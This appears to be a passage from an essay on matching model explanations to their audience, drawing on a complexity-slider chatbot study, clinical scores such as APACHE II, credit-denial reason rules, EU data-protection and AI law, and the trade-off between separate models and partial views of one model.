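A designer who divides a model for different audiences still has to guess what each reader wants. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, instead let readers decide, using a chatbot that answered questions about science. A slider next to each answer had five levels of complexity. The lowest level was meant for a college student and the highest for a senior researcher, with two stages of doctoral study and a postdoctoral researcher in between.

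Sixteen people took part, most of them from universities and with a background in science or engineering. Each named two scientific topics that interested them but they knew little or nothing about. They spent 15 minutes with the slider and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot, describing what they were doing as they worked. The researchers then interviewed them.

Thirteen of the 16 participants liked being able to change the level. The same number found the ordinary chatbot inconsistent, with too much detail or jargon in some answers and too little in others. Seven typed the level they wanted into their questions to the ordinary chatbot. Four of these seven had not yet seen the slider, which suggests that they wanted to control the level before the experiment gave them the idea.

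The levels worked less well. Ten people wanted them to be more distinct, and six said they could hardly tell neighbouring levels apart. Panigrahi and August later used 98 scientific questions to test whether each step up the scale increased the amount of jargon, the number of facts and the length of the answer. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the slider, increased jargon at every step for only 13% of the questions, and it never increased all three measures at every step. The best of the five models tested increased jargon at every step for 46%. With a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert, this rose to 80%. Newer models may do better, but a user of the original slider who moved from level four to level five often got a longer answer that was no more technical.

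The study shows what people like but provides little evidence of what they understand. Participants did two simple search tasks with each version, but Panigrahi and August report no comprehension scores. People also tend to judge difficulty by appearance, as Piltaver and colleagues found with decision trees. A reader with a slider might therefore choose the level that looks easiest, even if another level would lead to fewer mistakes.

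A slider for a risk score would avoid the need to sort readers into experts and novices, which Naqvi and colleagues found difficult. Most participants in the slider study were researchers, but they were beginners in the topics they had chosen, so a system that judged them by profession would have set the wrong level. A physician reading a score from another specialty is in the same position.

A chatbot can rewrite its answer for each level, but a score has to give the same result at every level. A slider for the hospital score could show more or less of a fixed model without changing any patient's estimated risk. The first level would show the total, the second the four subscores, the third the twelve findings with their points, and the fourth the exact cut-offs for each test.

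Readers may stop too early. Someone who stays at the second level sees a circulation subscore of 4 and has no reason to look further, even if one of the points is wrong. To find out how serious this is, an experimenter could plant an error among the twelve findings, let some physicians and patients choose their own level, and show others all twelve findings from the start. The experimenter would then compare how often each group noticed the error.

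## Practice: what doctors, regulators and the public are shown

Hospitals and lenders had to decide how much of a model to show each reader long before anyone ran experiments on the question. Their documents show how much detail designers and regulators considered useful, and sometimes why, but not how well people understood what they were shown.

### Short and long scores for the same profession

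Doctors use CURB-65 to judge how severe a case of pneumonia is and whether the patient can go home. Intensive care units use APACHE II, a score from 1985, to estimate how likely a newly admitted patient is to die in hospital.

| | CURB-65 | APACHE II |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 14 (12 measurements, age and earlier chronic illness) |
| Inputs that need a blood sample | 1 | 7 |
| Possible totals | 0 to 5 | 0 to 71 |
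| Main readers | The doctor treating the patient | Intensive care staff, researchers, people who compare hospitals |
| Who or what adds it up | The doctor, mentally | Staff with a form, or a computer |

The APACHE II total is not yet a risk. Turning it into one takes a second formula:

log odds of death = −3.517 + 0.146 × total + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + weight of the diagnosis

Two patients who each have a total of 25 and have had no surgery can have very different risks of death. If one has sepsis, with a weight of 0.113, the log odds are 0.246 and the risk is about 56%. If the other has taken a drug overdose, with a weight of −3.353, the log odds are −3.22 and the risk is about 4%. Few people could work this out at the bedside without a calculator. APACHE IV, a later version, has more than a hundred variables, most of them diagnoses, and needs software.

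Physicians read both kinds of score. Most bedside scores are short, but this is weak evidence against a larger size limit for experts, because other factors also keep the scores short.

Clinical scores are short partly because some data are slow to obtain. CRB-65, the four-item version of CURB-65, leaves out urea because a family doctor seldom has a blood result during the consultation. Similarly, SOFA needs several laboratory tests, while its quick version, qSOFA, has three items that staff can check at the bedside. The designers removed the slow items, and nothing suggests that these were also the hardest to remember. Scores are also kept short because staff work in a hurry and add up the points in their heads, and because a study with few deaths can't estimate many weights reliably.

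When software collects the inputs and does the sum, a score can grow from five terms to over a hundred, even though physicians' memories are no better. This suggests that time, arithmetic and data limit the length of bedside scores more than memory does. It doesn't show that physicians understand the long scores, because an intensive care specialist may look only at the final percentage. Clinical practice is therefore poor evidence for either side of the argument about chunks.

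### Four reasons for the applicant

Under Regulation B, American lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to get them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders don't have to give any particular number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The commentary cites no experiment to support that figure.

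The advice was still in force in late 2026. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July and narrowed the regulation's protections against discrimination, but did not change the comment on reasons. Two organisations sued over the rule in October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The CFPB had also withdrawn a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Neither the rule nor the withdrawal removed the duty to give specific reasons.

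The limit of four reasons applies to each refusal, not to the model behind it, which can have any number of variables. A lender may also give only a label, such as "length of residence", without adding that the applicant's was too short or how many points the applicant lost for it. And the lender has to name the true reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example.

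The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and list the factors with the largest gaps. The invented figures below are for a lender with a pass mark of 100.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
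|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Amounts owed | 15 | 23 | 26 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| New accounts | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Income | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 62 | 101 | 122 |

Both methods give payment history, amounts owed and length of credit history as reasons. The fourth reason is time in the current job under the first method and income under the second. Two honest lenders using the same model could therefore send this person different notices.

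The applicant might also read the notice as a list of things to fix. The four reasons are accurate, but under the first method the gaps add up to 31 points, so someone who closed all of them would reach 93 and be refused again.

A lender must list every factor that was a principal reason, so if five factors mattered equally, it could not follow the advice to stop at four. Applicants can also receive a second list, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors behind the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Neither list can replace the other, so an applicant may have as many as nine entries to read.

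From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). A complete list suits that purpose because customers can check each item separately against what they know about themselves, and a shorter list might leave out an error, such as a wrong income figure.

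### The whole model for the reviewer

Bank staff who check a credit model see far more of it. In April 2026 the American banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. They assess the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators recognise that complexity makes a model riskier, so they recommend closer scrutiny of complex models, but they set no limit on size.

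The guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reviewers do not always see everything about a model, because the company that sells it may keep its code, data or method secret. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank using such a model to understand how it works and to monitor its results.

The applicant gets about four labels, and the reviewer gets the model, or as much of it as the bank has. This resembles a size limit that varies with the audience, but the two readers also have different jobs. The applicant wants to know what went wrong in one case, while the reviewer has to find faults that could affect thousands. Even a reviewer would get the short notice if refused a loan. Reviewers are also largely modelling experts who work over a long period with documents in front of them, so the practice provides no evidence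 that knowledge of lending enlarges their chunks.

### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people concise, intelligible information, in plain language, about the use of their data, but it sets no numerical size limit. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information. They added that a company dealing with working professionals can assume more understanding than one dealing with children.

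Of these rules, this one comes closest to setting a limit by audience. But the standard covers all kinds of information, and the authorities did not translate it into a number of terms. An average is also a weak guide for a mixed audience, because if a phone company's average customer can only just follow a text, many other customers will be unable to follow it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what this duty means for a credit score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

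An Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted the company to show the phone customer other scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. This is, in effect, the information a reviewer would need.

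The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

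That answers a what-if question, and such an answer can be short even when the model is long. The ruling may also let a company hand over a simple points table, since the judges objected to complex formulas and long descriptions, and a six-line table may be neither.

A short explanation is hard to verify, and CK had good reason to distrust hers. The Court gave part of the checking to data protection authorities and courts. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must submit it to one of these bodies, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer may then have a short account while the authority or court has the details.

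Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that deployers can understand. Deployers are the organisations and professionals that use an AI system, such as banks and hospitals. The Act sets no limit on the number of terms in a model.

This duty does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone it. The date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the GDPR's duties in place, so people like CK don't have to wait for explanations.

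### The case for one common budget

The best argument for building one model small enough for everybody, despite these differences, is that people often need to discuss the same document. A patient who doubts a high-risk result can point to a line and tell the doctor it is wrong. If the doctor's version has twenty terms and the patient's has six, the disputed line may appear in only one of them. The mismatch can be worse, as in CK's case, where the information she received pointed to the opposite conclusion from the assessment the phone company relied on.

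Another argument is that nobody is an expert in every field. A cardiologist reading a kidney disease score knows more than a patient but less than a kidney specialist. In a hospital, the same printout may pass from a specialist to a junior doctor on the night shift and then to a social worker. A version that all of them can follow is safer than one that requires the specialist's training.

The third argument is that sorting readers by expertise makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people open a risk score on a public website, and 50 of them are physicians. A program that sorts both groups correctly 90% of the time will show the long version to 45 physicians and 95 lay people, so about two thirds of the people who see it will be lay people.

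Naqvi and colleagues found that asking people to rate their own expertise works badly, so a program might infer it from what they do. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had a language model estimate a user's expertise for each question they typed into a chatbot. The model received the question's text, keystroke timing, typing speed and backspace use. It also received ten earlier questions, normally from the same user, each with the user's rating of their own expertise on it.

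Forty students typed 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and a model estimated their expertise from the text and typing data on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Its estimates differed from the students' own ratings by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method in the comparison. But that earlier method did worse than a program that called everyone a novice would have done. The students rated themselves as novices on 651 of the questions, so such a program would have been off by only about 0.95 levels. Most of the improvement also didn't depend on the typing data, since the model's error was 0.49 levels with the text alone.

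In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated their satisfaction with answers adapted to their estimated level of expertise at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.59 for answers that ignored expertise. Answers adapted to the students' own ratings of their expertise did about as well, at 4.01. These scores measure satisfaction, not understanding, and the expertise levels treated as correct were self-ratings.

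The method would be harder to use for a risk score or a loan. The estimates were less accurate when the ten examples came from other people, and a loan applicant who visits a website once has no earlier questions to use as examples. Park and colleagues also warn that fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can change how someone types. A bank that used typing to choose an explanation could mistake a disabled accountant for a beginner. The students' own ratings also rose and fell within a session as they got used to a topic or met something unfamiliar, which supports the second argument for a common version.

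### What everyone would lose

A single size limit has to suit the least expert reader, so physicians and reviewers would lose terms they could have used, and the loss can be serious. Without the diagnosis, for example, the APACHE II formula would estimate a risk of about 53% for both the patient with sepsis and the patient with an overdose. That is nearly right for the first and far too high for the second.

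The loss isn't always so large. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared two kinds of interpretable model with two kinds of *black box*, a model too complicated for people to follow. They used the models to predict which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and to estimate house prices near Seattle. On general measures of accuracy, the interpretable models and the black boxes did about equally well. The black boxes did better only on a measure suited to the purpose, such as how many of the quarter of students with the highest predicted risk were really at risk. That measure matters to a school that can afford tutoring for a quarter of its students. A designer who checks only overall accuracy may therefore miss what is lost by using a smaller model.

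Bell and colleagues also found that people anticipated the output of black boxes at least as well as that of interpretable models. When people looked for the most important variable in a decision tree, they often chose the one at the top, whether or not it was the right answer. Extra information helped only if it didn't confuse them. These results weaken the case for giving everyone the smallest model, because giving up accuracy may not improve understanding. They don't show that readers can cope with more terms, since the black boxes differed from the other models in much more than length.

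### Different models or different views

A designer can give the patient and the doctor different documents by fitting a separate model for each, or by fitting one model and showing each reader a different part of it.

Separate models for patients and doctors will sometimes contradict each other. Suppose both sort patients into high and low risk, and the patient's model is right for 80% of people and the doctor's for 85%. The two must disagree on at least 5% of patients. If they never misclassify the same person, they disagree on 35%, and the doctor would have to explain to about one patient in three why one of the models is wrong.

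The law also makes it difficult to explain a decision with a separate model. American lenders must give reasons that relate to the factors they "actually considered or scored", and the European judges asked for the procedure "actually applied". A shorter view of the real model can pass both tests, but a simple model that the bank fitted only for its letters to customers would fail them wherever it departed from the real one. Designers therefore have a good reason to prefer views to separate models, even if they are convinced that experts can handle more terms.

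A view can also mislead if the terms it leaves out could have changed the result. For an additive score, a designer can check this exactly. A short list proves that a patient is high-risk if its points alone reach the threshold. It proves that a patient is low-risk if the total would stay below the threshold even with every unlisted finding present.

In the invented hospital score with twelve findings, the threshold is 10 and the highest possible total is 25. Confusion (4), low blood pressure (3) and low blood oxygen (3) add up to 10, so these three lines are enough to show that a patient is high-risk. Showing that a patient is low-risk takes at least six lines, because the list has to rule out at least 16 of the 25 points. The six most heavily weighted findings add up to 17, but no five reach 16.

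The explanation for the 80-year-old patient with 9 points needs even more reasons. The seven findings this patient doesn't have are worth exactly 16 points together, so if the list omits any of them, the total could still be 10. The number of reasons needed therefore depends on how close the case is to the threshold, regardless of who is reading. A limit of four reasons will be more than enough for some patients and too low for others.

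The designer can keep the list short by adding a line for everything else. This patient's sheet could read: low blood pressure 3, raised creatinine 2, age 2, all other findings 2, total 9. The patient can check the sum, and the doctor can open the last line to see the fast pulse and fast breathing. The refused loan applicant, by contrast, gets four labels with no points and no line for the rest, so they can't tell how much of the decision those labels explain.
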